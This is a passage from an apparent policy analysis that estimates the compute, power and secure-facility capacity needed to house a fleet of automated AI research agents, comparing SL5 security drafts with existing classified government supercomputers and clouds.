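For inference this is a minor problem. Groups of accelerators that each hold a full copy of the model can work independently, so a fleet can be split among several enclaves. A new model's weights fit on a few drives, which a courier could probably deliver within a day. But each additional enclave is another place where someone could steal the weights.

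Training, by contrast, requires accelerators to exchange updates constantly. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model together almost in real time. They warn that such connections expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept the traffic. The draft's rules would prevent a company from training a covered model this way. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical drives, but they consider it speculative.

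An automated research workforce could therefore be spread across several medium-sized sites, but the training run for its successor would have to fit into one. It's unclear how large that site may be. The draft has rules for protected cables between buildings, so a whole campus might count as a single facility. Limiting an enclave to one building would constrain training much more.

The wider SL5 network can span several sites. Traffic between them must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. But Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether long-distance links can be made safe enough against leading states. Jeremie and Edouard Harris heard similar doubts and proposed keeping everything in one region. If long-distance links can't be made safe enough, each site would need its own experiment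 compute next to its enclave, and a company could no longer run experiments wherever it had spare chips.

### Would RAND's simpler design do?

RAND's August 2026 design for a secure inference data center, which uses one-way data links, is meant to provide SL5 protection with proven technology. It avoids many of the draft's open questions because the facility would only run models, not train them.

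*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation from that March, helps to explain the design's limits. To protect an AI data center from a state attacker, Comer and Young started from the losses the owner most wants to avoid and listed the steps a data center has to perform. Then they removed every step and feature they could do without, and worked out rules for the rest. The presentation doesn't name the later design, but Steve Comer works at RAND, and the presentation's choices closely match the limits RAND describes.

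Comer and Young compare the stripped-down facility to a factory. It has fixed software, custom equipment and no networking, accepts few physical deliveries, keeps hardly anyone on site, and does work that can tolerate delays and interruptions. They also conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". The SL5 draft takes roughly that approach, adding to a general catalogue of controls for federal computers. Comer and Young may well be right about security, because removing software also removes its vulnerabilities. The SL5 draft accepts more complexity so that researchers can keep working.

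Some research tasks would suit the factory because questions can be sent and answers returned in batches, and a delay of a few hours does little harm. For example, a model could review code overnight, grade other models' output or propose a hundred experiments from last week's results.

Most agents use tools repeatedly. A coding agent, for example, runs a test, reads the error and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times in one task. Because the design limits connectivity, the agent's tools would probably have to run outside the protected section, so each attempt would cross a tightly controlled boundary twice. Even short waits at each crossing would add up to hours. Each new model may also need different software, but the system's security depends on its staying the same, so each change would require another round of checks. The design doesn't suit fine-tuning or interpretability research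 at all.

Repairs might be another obstacle. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. A site that admits few people could leave broken machines in place and rely on spares, but it would then need more accelerators to run the same number of agents.

The RAND design therefore looks suitable for only a small part of a research fleet. The claim that it "can be built today" also needs some caution, because the technology may be proven but a complete facility is not. RAND recommends that others now begin detailed design and prototyping.

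### What existing standards leave out

SCIF rules aren't alone in overlooking AI. The standards that companies use for ordinary data centers have the same problem.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares several widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. They include the main catalogues from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, and the international ISO 27001. The foundation found that they work well for the environments they were designed for but miss important features of AI training:

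- Ordinary standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data center. In a training cluster most of the traffic flows between accelerators, where there are few places to inspect it and monitoring tools may be too slow.
- The small controllers that let administrators restart and update machines remotely form a network of their own, and an attacker who gets into it could spread through the whole cluster.
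- During a long training run the company regularly saves checkpoints so that it can recover from a failure. Each is a portable copy of the model, but existing standards don't adequately cover their protection.
- Outside classified settings, data center standards rarely demand enough control over electromagnetic emissions.

Government rules could fill the emissions gap, because SCIF standards already deal with emissions. The other three gaps would remain in a SCIF. Checkpoints could be especially troublesome for automated research, because agents that train many experimental models will create copies faster than any human team.

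The Foundation for American Innovation looked only at training sites with a single owner and user, and it expects inference and shared ownership to make the problem considerably more complicated. An automated research facility would run inference from the start, and on a government machine or a commercial cloud it would also involve shared responsibility. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights protected, and the operator wants to be sure neither is running something malicious. An AI company that moved its agents into a national laboratory would have to trust the laboratory's administrators with its most valuable asset, and the laboratory would have to run software it hadn't written.

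In their analysis for NIST, released in July 2026 as draft Special Publication 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson conclude that established standards, guidelines and best practices specifically for AI data center security are lacking. The draft is meant to help prepare such guidelines, and it compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security guide. Much more traffic passes in and out of an AI data center than a supercomputer, because an AI data center may handle a constant stream of requests and exchange data with outside systems. Like the SL5 draft, the NIST draft treats AI agents as potential insiders.

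But it covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. Those parts take longest to prepare, and the SL5 draft concentrates on several of them. NIST's guidelines also don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve, so a classified facility might never have to follow them.

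The expectations in the NIST draft could still have influence through federal purchasing. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's client alert, suggests that they may end up in procurement requirements. Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026.

NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop that July suggests which other standards are coming. A RAND researcher spoke about a standard for SL3, two levels below what automated research may need. Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, and Luis Cosio, another of its authors, presented "AI705", which adapts the SCIF rules for secure work areas and emissions protection to frontier AI data centers. A company that breaks ground before these standards are final will have to guess what an accrediting official will require, and mistakes in the shielding will be the most expensive to correct.

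## How much computing would an automated research workforce need?

The planner of a secured facility has to know how many agents it will hold, and how many chips and how much power they will use. Most forecasts of AI's energy use start instead from supply, such as the growth of data centers or planned chip deployment, according to *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by an energy engineer. Starting from the agents' demand is harder because developers publish little about what their agents consume, but the calculation itself is short.

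### From agents to megawatts

The power that a fleet of agents needs is:

**facility power = (agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per accelerator) × facility watts per accelerator**

The number of accelerators needed is the agents' total output divided by the output of one accelerator. Suppose 100 agents each write 50 tokens a second, or 5,000 in total. If one accelerator can produce 500 tokens a second, the agents need 10 accelerators. If each accelerator accounts for 1.8 kilowatts of facility power, the site draws 18 kilowatts. These inputs are illustrative, and only the power per accelerator has much public evidence behind it.

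*Tokens per second per agent* is an agent's output averaged over time, including time spent waiting for a test to finish or a person to reply. Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that humans think at 100 tokens a minute, or less than 2 a second, so an agent that averaged 50 a second would "think" about 30 times as fast.

*Tokens per second per accelerator* is a chip's combined output for all the agents it serves. Chips have to read the model's weights from memory to write the next token, and one reading can serve many agents at once. A chip shared by many agents therefore produces far more in total than one serving a single agent, although each agent gets its tokens more slowly. Because writing tokens depends on these memory reads, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections for AI hardware, sizes its research agents by memory bandwidth (how fast chips can read their memory), but measures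 overall compute by arithmetic speed.

The leading developers don't publish how many tokens per second each chip generates when running their best models. The rate varies with the size of the model, the chip and the amount of text each agent is working with. Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast implies a low rate. If 10 million chips produced his 14 trillion tokens a day, each would generate about 16 tokens per second, roughly a thirtieth of the illustrative 500.

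*Facility watts per accelerator* is easier to estimate, because OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computing uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that this powered 103,000, then 386,000, then 1.7 million H100 equivalents. That is about 1.9 kilowatts per H100 equivalent in 2023, 1.6 in 2024 and 1.1 in 2025. The figure fell because newer chips do more work per watt. Jeremie and Edouard Harris's plan for 2 million H100s on 3 to 5 gigawatts allows 1.5 to 2.5 kilowatts each.

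The illustrative 1.8 kilowatts is therefore high for a site full of new chips, which might need 40% less. It is still a sensible figure for planning, because a site that runs short of power can't easily get more, and the uncertainty about throughput is much larger than 40%.

### Three fleets

The smallest of the three fleets below matches the only large deployment with a public count, about 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The other two are round numbers for a company that has automated much more of its research. All the results are simple arithmetic from illustrative inputs, not measurements.

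| Agents | Accelerators | Facility power | Power if throughput is ten times lower | Power if throughput is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 5 MW | 54 MW | 0.5 MW |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 180 MW | 1.8 GW | 18 MW |
| 10 million | 1 million | 1.8 GW | 18 GW | 180 MW |

A tenfold error in estimated throughput changes the computing needed tenfold. At the low end of the throughput range, a million agents would need nearly as much power as all of OpenAI's computing used at the end of 2025, while at the high end a fairly ordinary data center could run them.

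The 30,000 figure leaves out Anthropic's agents on other platforms and doesn't measure how much work the agents were doing. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) distinguishes a "digital employee" that works full time from today's typical assistant, which spends most of its time waiting for the next command. Anthropic's agents seem to fall in between, since they spend around 80% of their session time waiting for people. If the 30,000 include waiting agents, and each agent writes 50 tokens a second when active, the average is only 10 tokens a second.

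Another of the company's figures also suggests that 50 tokens a second is too high as an average. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If those decisions all came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. At that rate, it would have written 4,000 tokens per decision, which is a lot for routine steps like opening a file or running a test. The monitor may also cover agents on other platforms, in which case each agent made fewer decisions and 50 looks even less plausible.

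### What agents seem to cost

Spending figures allow a check that doesn't depend on tokens at all, and they point to a much larger fleet of chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine research agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. OpenAI's figures give a similar answer. Its median researcher's daily $600 of inference, at customer prices, spread over about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, comes to about $24 an hour. (This mixes an average with a median, so it is only a rough comparison.)

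Converting dollars into chips requires an hourly cost per chip. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch's median estimate is that the company was using 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the start of that period. That works out to about $1.70 per H100-equivalent hour, or less if the fleet grew during those six months, as it probably did.

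Customer prices are much higher than the cost of the chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. If the same margin applies to the $22 price of an agent-hour, that hour costs the company about $3.30. This would pay for about two H100 equivalents, compared with only a tenth of one in the illustrative inputs.

This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The $18,000 may include experiments the agents ran, and Anthropic's margin may not apply to OpenAI. If the $22 was the cost of the compute and not a customer price, each agent would have used about 13 H100 equivalents.

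But each agent probably needs more than a tenth of a chip. The formula counts only the tokens that agents write, and a research agent also reads huge amounts of code, logs and earlier results, which takes up the chips' time and memory. One agent may also call on several others to help with a task. Agents that often wait for people would use less than two chips on average, so one chip per agent seems at least as plausible as ten agents per chip.

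### Other estimates of an AI workforce

The most optimistic estimates assume very little computing per worker. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI calls the estimate a "speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation". If 10 million workers shared all of the roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI had for inference at the end of 2025, each would get less than a tenth of one, which is close to the illustrative inputs.

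In *Compute as People*, Milkweed reaches a figure about five times higher. He converts tasks into tokens, applies the prices AI companies charge and the cost of running an H100, and concludes that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert labour. He too restricts the claim to tasks models already solve. At that rate, the 4 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia had installed worldwide by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, compared with roughly a billion human knowledge workers. Aschenbrenner's hundred million researchers on tens of millions of chips would each have a few tenths of a chip.

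These estimates count human-equivalent workers, not agents, and speed alone is a poor basis for converting between the two. If an agent that writes 30 times as fast as a person thinks counted as 30 workers, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would be a workforce of 900,000. The company's reported pace of progress does not suggest that it has gained anything like that many good researchers. Agents repeat themselves, follow bad ideas and wait for experiments, so a facility's value depends much more on how good its agents are than on how many tokens they produce.

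A useful workforce might also be small. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. It argues that a similar number of human-level AI researchers should be enough to speed up the work substantially. Anthropic already runs that many agents, but they are not yet human-level researchers. If they reach that level, tens of thousands of them could greatly speed up a developer's research, and the proposals for millions would be about speeding it up further.

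### The experiments need chips too

Agents that can't run experiments will soon have little useful research to do. If *k* is the ratio of experiment compute to the inference compute that runs the agents, the facility needs (1 + *k*) times the inference compute. For example, if *k* is 3, agents that occupy 100,000 accelerators need 300,000 more for experiments. Thiergart and colleagues place these experiments outside the weight enclaves but inside the secured network, so all 400,000 accelerators would need secured space.

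No developer publishes *k*. Epoch reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D), including training, and inference for its products. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D, and most of that was for research and experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch sees the same pattern at other AI companies.

Anthropic devotes even more of its compute to R&D. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, or 27%. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. That category combines the agents, their experiments and the final training of new models, because Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource" and doesn't disclose the split.

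Anthropic seems to track at least part of the missing figure. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used 6% of the company's compute for AI research and 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI. To calculate the second percentage, Anthropic must have measured the total compute used by AI-driven research, a figure that would be very helpful for sizing a secured facility.

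Industry-wide statistics don't help much. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) says in a footnote that reliable data on the split between training, inference and R&D are hard to obtain. The International Energy Agency says that energy use has shifted decisively to inference, and McKinsey expects inference to overtake training from 2027. But a report by Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear, because high demand may also encourage companies to train larger models. "Inference" in such statistics also mostly means serving customers. A company's own research agents perform inference too, but Anthropic records their use under R&D in its accounts.

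A very rough estimate of *k* is still possible. Two thirds of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was nearly 800,000 H100 equivalents. If half of that went to experiments, as Epoch's finding about OpenAI would suggest, Anthropic's experiments used about 400,000. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 435,000. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents used one accelerator each, *k* would be about 13. With two accelerators per agent it would be nearly 7, and with the illustrative tenth of an accelerator it would be over 100.

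A leading developer's experiments probably use far more chips than its agents do, so counting agents alone would greatly understate the size of the facility needed. A company that wanted to move all its present research into secured buildings might need space for 400,000 accelerators even if it had only 30,000 agents.

The ratio should fall as agents multiply. A company with enough chips can start another thousand agents in minutes, but they don't necessarily need many more experiments. They might plan the existing ones better, check each other's work or study old results. They can also make experiments use less computing, for example by finding smaller tests that predict the results of big ones.

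thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding of no evidence that experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms would significantly bottleneck progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR added that it wasn't confident in this assessment and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times. Anthropic also has hundreds of thousands of chips for experiments, so agents in a small secured facility could run short of compute much sooner.

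### How quickly demand grows

Developers' computing fleets have grown very fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while its power use tripled each year. Power use grew more slowly because chips improved, but this offset only a small part of the growth. Epoch reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

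R&D accounts for most of the growth in Anthropic's compute spending. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, spending on serving customers rose about 2.3-fold, while Tom's Hardware estimates that spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Anthropic has since signed contracts for far more computing, and Tom's Hardware values the deals named in the filing at roughly $800 billion. It estimates that the five with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, compared with Anthropic's total compute spending of about $18 billion a year in early 2026.

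The world's supply of AI compute is growing more slowly than the leading developers' compute. AI 2027 forecast that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. If the leading developers keep quadrupling their compute, they will have to take a growing share of the world's chips, which they can't keep doing for many years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 analysis that found demand for tokens apparently growing much faster than supply.

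Agents also become cheaper to run as models and software improve. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. It attributes both reductions to lower prices and better efficiency, and says it preserved its margins. A 40% saving lets the same chips do about 1.7 times as many tasks, a large improvement but much less than a year's growth in the fleet.

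So far, the companies appear to have used these savings to run more agents on longer tasks. At OpenAI, agent time more than tripled relative to human time over the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex, its coding agent, writes 99.8% of the tokens the company generates internally each week. Some of that growth is outside research, since the number of non-developers using Codex at OpenAI rose 12-fold after August 2025. A secured facility could leave out agents that work for finance or legal departments.

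The investor Tunguz says OpenAI's compute spending rose 40-fold and bought three times the work-hours. If both numbers covered the same period, the cost of an agent-hour would have risen about 13-fold. But OpenAI's threefold figure compares agent time with human time, so it doesn't show that agent time tripled over that period. The cost of an agent-hour could still be rising, since companies may be giving each agent a larger model and more time to think. In that case, a plan based on today's cost per agent would be too small.

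Hardware alone wouldn't stop a leading developer from running a million agents. If each accelerator ran ten agents, a million would have occupied about 8% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. If each agent needed its own accelerator, they would have occupied 84%, leaving too little for customers and experiments. Human review may be the tighter limit for now. The Next Web reports that human code review has become a constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more code, and a million agents would write far more. This constraint would ease if agents could reliably review one another's work.

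### Three demand cases

The number of chips per agent is so uncertain that it is safer to fix the size of the facility and let the number of agents vary. The three cases below use 1.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent and set *k* to 9, 3 and 1, assuming that experiments need a smaller share of the chips as the fleet grows.

| Case | Accelerators for agents | Accelerators for experiments | Total | Facility power | Agents, at ten per accelerator | Agents, at one per accelerator |
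|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 | 54 MW | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 720 MW | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Large | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million | 3.6 GW | 10 million | 1 million |

The small case would suit a single protected project. If throughput is high, it could run as many agents as Anthropic's main platform does, but it would have less than a tenth of Anthropic's estimated experiment compute. The middle case is about equal to all the compute a leading developer used for research at the end of 2025, excluding final training runs and serving customers. The large case has as many accelerators as the campus Harris and Harris propose.

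With the newest chips, at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, the three cases would need roughly 33 megawatts, 440 megawatts and 2.2 gigawatts. None of the cases includes the final training of a new model. A developer that trained its next model on the same site would have to add chips or interrupt the research during training.

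## How much computing do secured government facilities hold now?

El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, with about 44,500 accelerators, is the only classified machine with public figures that is large enough for even the small demand case of 30,000. It mainly runs simulations of nuclear weapons. The Energy Department has announced a much larger machine, but it is for unclassified science and private investors have yet to pay for it. Companies are selling more classified cloud services, but they rarely reveal how many accelerators they have.

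The table lists the main facilities, with one commercial AI campus at the end for comparison. A dash marks a figure that is secret or unconfirmed.

| Facility | Owner | Approved for | Accelerators | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | Energy Department | Classified work | 44,544 AMD MI300A | About 35 MW | Dedicated January 2025 |
| Venado, Los Alamos | Energy Department | Classified work | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | – | On a classified network since 2025 |
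| Mission, Los Alamos | Energy Department | National security work | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number unconfirmed | – | Planned |
| NSA data center, Utah | US intelligence agencies | Classified work | – | 65 MW | Power figure from 2013 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Energy Department, with AMD co-investing | Unclassified work | About 4,030 AMD MI355X | – | Opened November 2026 |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Energy Department | Unclassified work | – | – | Due in 2028 |
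| Equinox, Argonne | Energy Department | Unclassified work | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | – | Due in 2026, opening unconfirmed |
| Solstice, Argonne | Energy Department and private partners | Unclassified work | 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | – | Planned |
| Nuclear security cloud | Amazon | Secret/Restricted Data | – | – | Announced June 2026 |
| Secret cloud for industry | Amazon | Secret work | – | – | Announced June 2026 |
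| CoreWeave and Leidos cloud | CoreWeave | Work in SCIFs | – | – | Announced July 2026 |
| Amazon's wider government expansion | Amazon | – | – | Reportedly 1.3 GW | Unconfirmed |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | Commercial work | Equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors | 751 MW | Operating |

### Classified government machines

El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). Its peak power is 34.8 megawatts according to Lockwood's reference page *El Capitan*, and slightly above 35 megawatts according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer*. Both figures seem to cover only the computer, so the facility's power would be higher.

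El Capitan could hold about 3,700 copies of a frontier model with a terabyte of weights. The machine has 11,136 nodes (individual computers), each with 512 gigabytes of fast memory. Two nodes could barely store the weights for one copy, so this estimate assumes three nodes per copy, which would leave some room for the agents' tasks.

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has a much smaller machine, Venado, that already runs an AI company's model. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network early in 2025 and had installed OpenAI's o3 on it by August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, share the machine and use it to study problems such as how plutonium ages. OpenAI had announced the arrangement in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* and said that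 Microsoft would help with the installation.

OpenAI's installation of o3 on Venado shows that an AI company will put its weights on a government machine under some conditions. But OpenAI already sold o3 to customers, and its purpose on Venado was to help weapons scientists with their own work. A developer would take a much bigger risk by installing an unreleased model that could do most of the developer's research.

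Venado's 2,560 accelerators are slightly fewer than the 3,000 that the small case sets aside for running agents. They could run 2,560 to 25,600 agents, at one to ten agents per accelerator. That would leave no accelerators for the experiments, which would need 27,000.

Los Alamos has chosen Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips for three more machines, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (2026). One, Mission, is for national security work, and another, Vision, is for open science, including research on foundation models and AI agents.

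The NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, runs a data center near Salt Lake City, Utah. The NSA says it operates the site for the Director of National Intelligence. KCUR (2013) reported that the complex cost $1.2 billion, had four halls totaling 100,000 square feet, and needed 65 megawatts of power. The agency wouldn't say how many servers the complex would contain.

At 1.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, 65 megawatts could run about 36,000 H100 equivalents, enough for the small case. But we can infer little from the power supply about what is in the building. The NSA seems to have built the center largely to store data. In WYSU (2013), William Binney, a former technical director at the agency turned whistleblower, estimated that the center could handle five zettabytes, about 100 years of the world's communications.

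Installing modern accelerators in secured government facilities might require major building work, because each rack uses 30 to 250 kilowatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

### The Energy Department's science machines

The department's recent AI projects are mostly unclassified. They are part of the Genesis Mission, a program that President Trump started in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI.

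Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, is the first new machine for the program. The Department of Energy (2025) attributed its unusually fast construction to a partnership with AMD. According to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026), Lux opened to scientific users in November 2026 and has about 4,030 accelerators, a number TechRadar calculated from the published performance figures.

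Lux is partly for rent, unlike supercomputers used for weapons work. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reserves half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year for the Genesis Mission and the other half for AMD and paying users. That second half is enough to run about 200 nodes, or 1,600 accelerators, continuously. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month period, enough to run about 320 accelerators continuously. An AI company could rent time on Lux, but even the entire half open to AMD and paying users is equivalent to only about 4,000 H100s.

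Lux also lacks the security that automated research might need. It uses the department's "Moderate" controls, which permit export-controlled data but not classified data. Oak Ridge plans to add stronger controls that would cover medical records and some weapons-related technology, but these would still fall far short of that level of protection.

Oak Ridge will get a larger machine, Discovery, in 2028, and its users will get access in 2029, according to Electronics360.

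The biggest plans are at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. In October 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promised two machines there, Equinox with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Solstice with 100,000. Equinox was due in 2026, but in mid-2026 Argonne still described both as "in the planning stages". There seem to have been no reports since then that Equinox has opened.

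The plan for Solstice has also changed to use Vera Rubin chips, according to *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, gentic.news' AI-written summary of an Nvidia blog post. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies for ideas on how to build, operate and finance a national AI center with 100,000 GPUs. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia is the anchor partner. The center is probably Solstice, or at least a successor to it.

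Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that the center needs at least $6 billion in private investment in the first 18 months. Argonne wants to avoid using much taxpayer money and is inviting organisations to reserve capacity or share the cost, so an AI company might be able to buy access. However, the center is for university and medical researchers. The Energy Department also wants its new Argonne machines to be "seamlessly connected" with scientific instruments and data across its laboratories, which is almost the opposite of what the draft SL5 standard requires.

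### Classified commercial clouds

Cloud companies can add secure computing without the government buying a supercomputer. On June 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, announced a cloud with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud authorised to handle such data across the whole organisation. The cloud will support engineering, simulation, data analysis and the agency's first Genesis Mission projects.

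The same day, Amazon announced a Secret cloud for companies' classified work (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). It also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. A Secret cloud that sells to companies is potentially more useful to an AI developer than one that serves only agencies. But a developer's own research is usually not classified, so the developer might first need a government contract that covered the research.

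CoreWeave plans to run its AI cloud inside SCIFs, with Leidos handling accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin argues that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. This is plausible for a service that runs existing models for intelligence analysts, who may need only a few thousand accelerators. A research fleet of several hundred thousand would need far more chips and power.

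The Pentagon wants to train models in secure data centers as well as run them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on classified data. The training would use a copy of the model inside an accredited data center, and the Pentagon would still own the data. The military already uses commercial models in classified settings, including to analyse targets in Iran, but those models can only read classified data and do not learn from it.

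Such a project would place the weights of advanced models inside accredited buildings and give both sides useful experience. But it is designed to keep the AI company's employees away from the data, and they would enter only rarely and with a security clearance. At an automated research facility, those employees would have to enter every day to direct the agents.

Amazon has reportedly planned what may be the largest government cloud project, with up to $50 billion of spending and about 1.3 gigawatts of computing for government customers. Neither those figures nor the share for secret work is confirmed. If Amazon built all of it and filled it with accelerators that use 1.8 kilowatts each, it could hold about 720,000 H100 equivalents, well above the middle case. The secure part could be many times smaller if most of the capacity were for unclassified work.

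### Comparison with the demand cases

To compare these machines with the demand cases, this section measures both in H100 equivalents. By the makers' specifications, each MI300A chip in El Capitan and each Grace Hopper chip in Venado roughly matches one H100 in computing power. Each MI355X chip in Lux, and each of the Blackwell chips that the Energy Department first announced for Solstice, equals about two and a half. The table shows how much of each case a site could supply if researchers had sole use of it.

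| Site | H100 equivalents | Small case (30,000) | Middle case (400,000) | Large case (2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,600 | 9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Lux | 10,000 | 33% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| El Capitan | 44,500 | 150% | 11% | 2% |
| Solstice, as first announced | 250,000 | 830% | 63% | 13% |
| Project Rainier | 471,000 | 1,600% | 120% | 24% |

El Capitan and Venado together have about a tenth of the computing power of Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The estimates for Rainier come from researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia, as reported by Help Net Security, and the comparison assumes that their "high-end processors" are H100s. The same researchers estimate that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts, more than eight times as much as El Capitan.

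Solstice could exceed the middle case if Argonne builds it with Vera Rubin chips, which are much faster than Blackwells. It would still be an unclassified machine.

### Why a developer couldn't use all of it

The percentages for the government machines are too high, mainly because the machines already have work to do. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and relies on simulation to judge whether its ageing weapons still work. When El Capitan arrived, Rob Neely, who directs Livermore's weapon simulation program, said in HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivers world's fastest direct liquid-cooled exascale supercomputer* (2024) that a large team had been preparing applications for it. Even Tuolumne, its smaller companion system, is reserved for unclassified science, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*.

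If the NNSA gave a developer a tenth of El Capitan, which would be a large concession, the developer would have about 4,500 accelerators, or 15% of the number in the small case. In an emergency the government could hand over the whole machine, but weapons work on it would stop for as long as the agents ran.

The laboratories also have growing AI needs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia trained a shared language model without pooling their data. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data, then software averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back for the next round. An NNSA program director said the agency will need to train and retrain models on classified data continually, which will take time on the same machines.

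Researchers on that project also found that a standard program for training language models scaled well on El Capitan, so the machine can do more than simulation. But the laboratories were protecting their data and could accept the risk of sending weights from site to site, a risk that would be much greater for a frontier developer.

El Capitan's chip count is an uncertain guide to how much AI work it could do. Weapons simulations need very precise 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models can use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that El Capitan was second in the world and Lux only 14th on the November 2026 list, which ranks supercomputers by 64-bit speed. Yet the director of Oak Ridge said that Lux would have three times El Capitan's AI performance, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If he were right, El Capitan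 would be equivalent to only about 3,300 H100s for AI, too few for even the small case.

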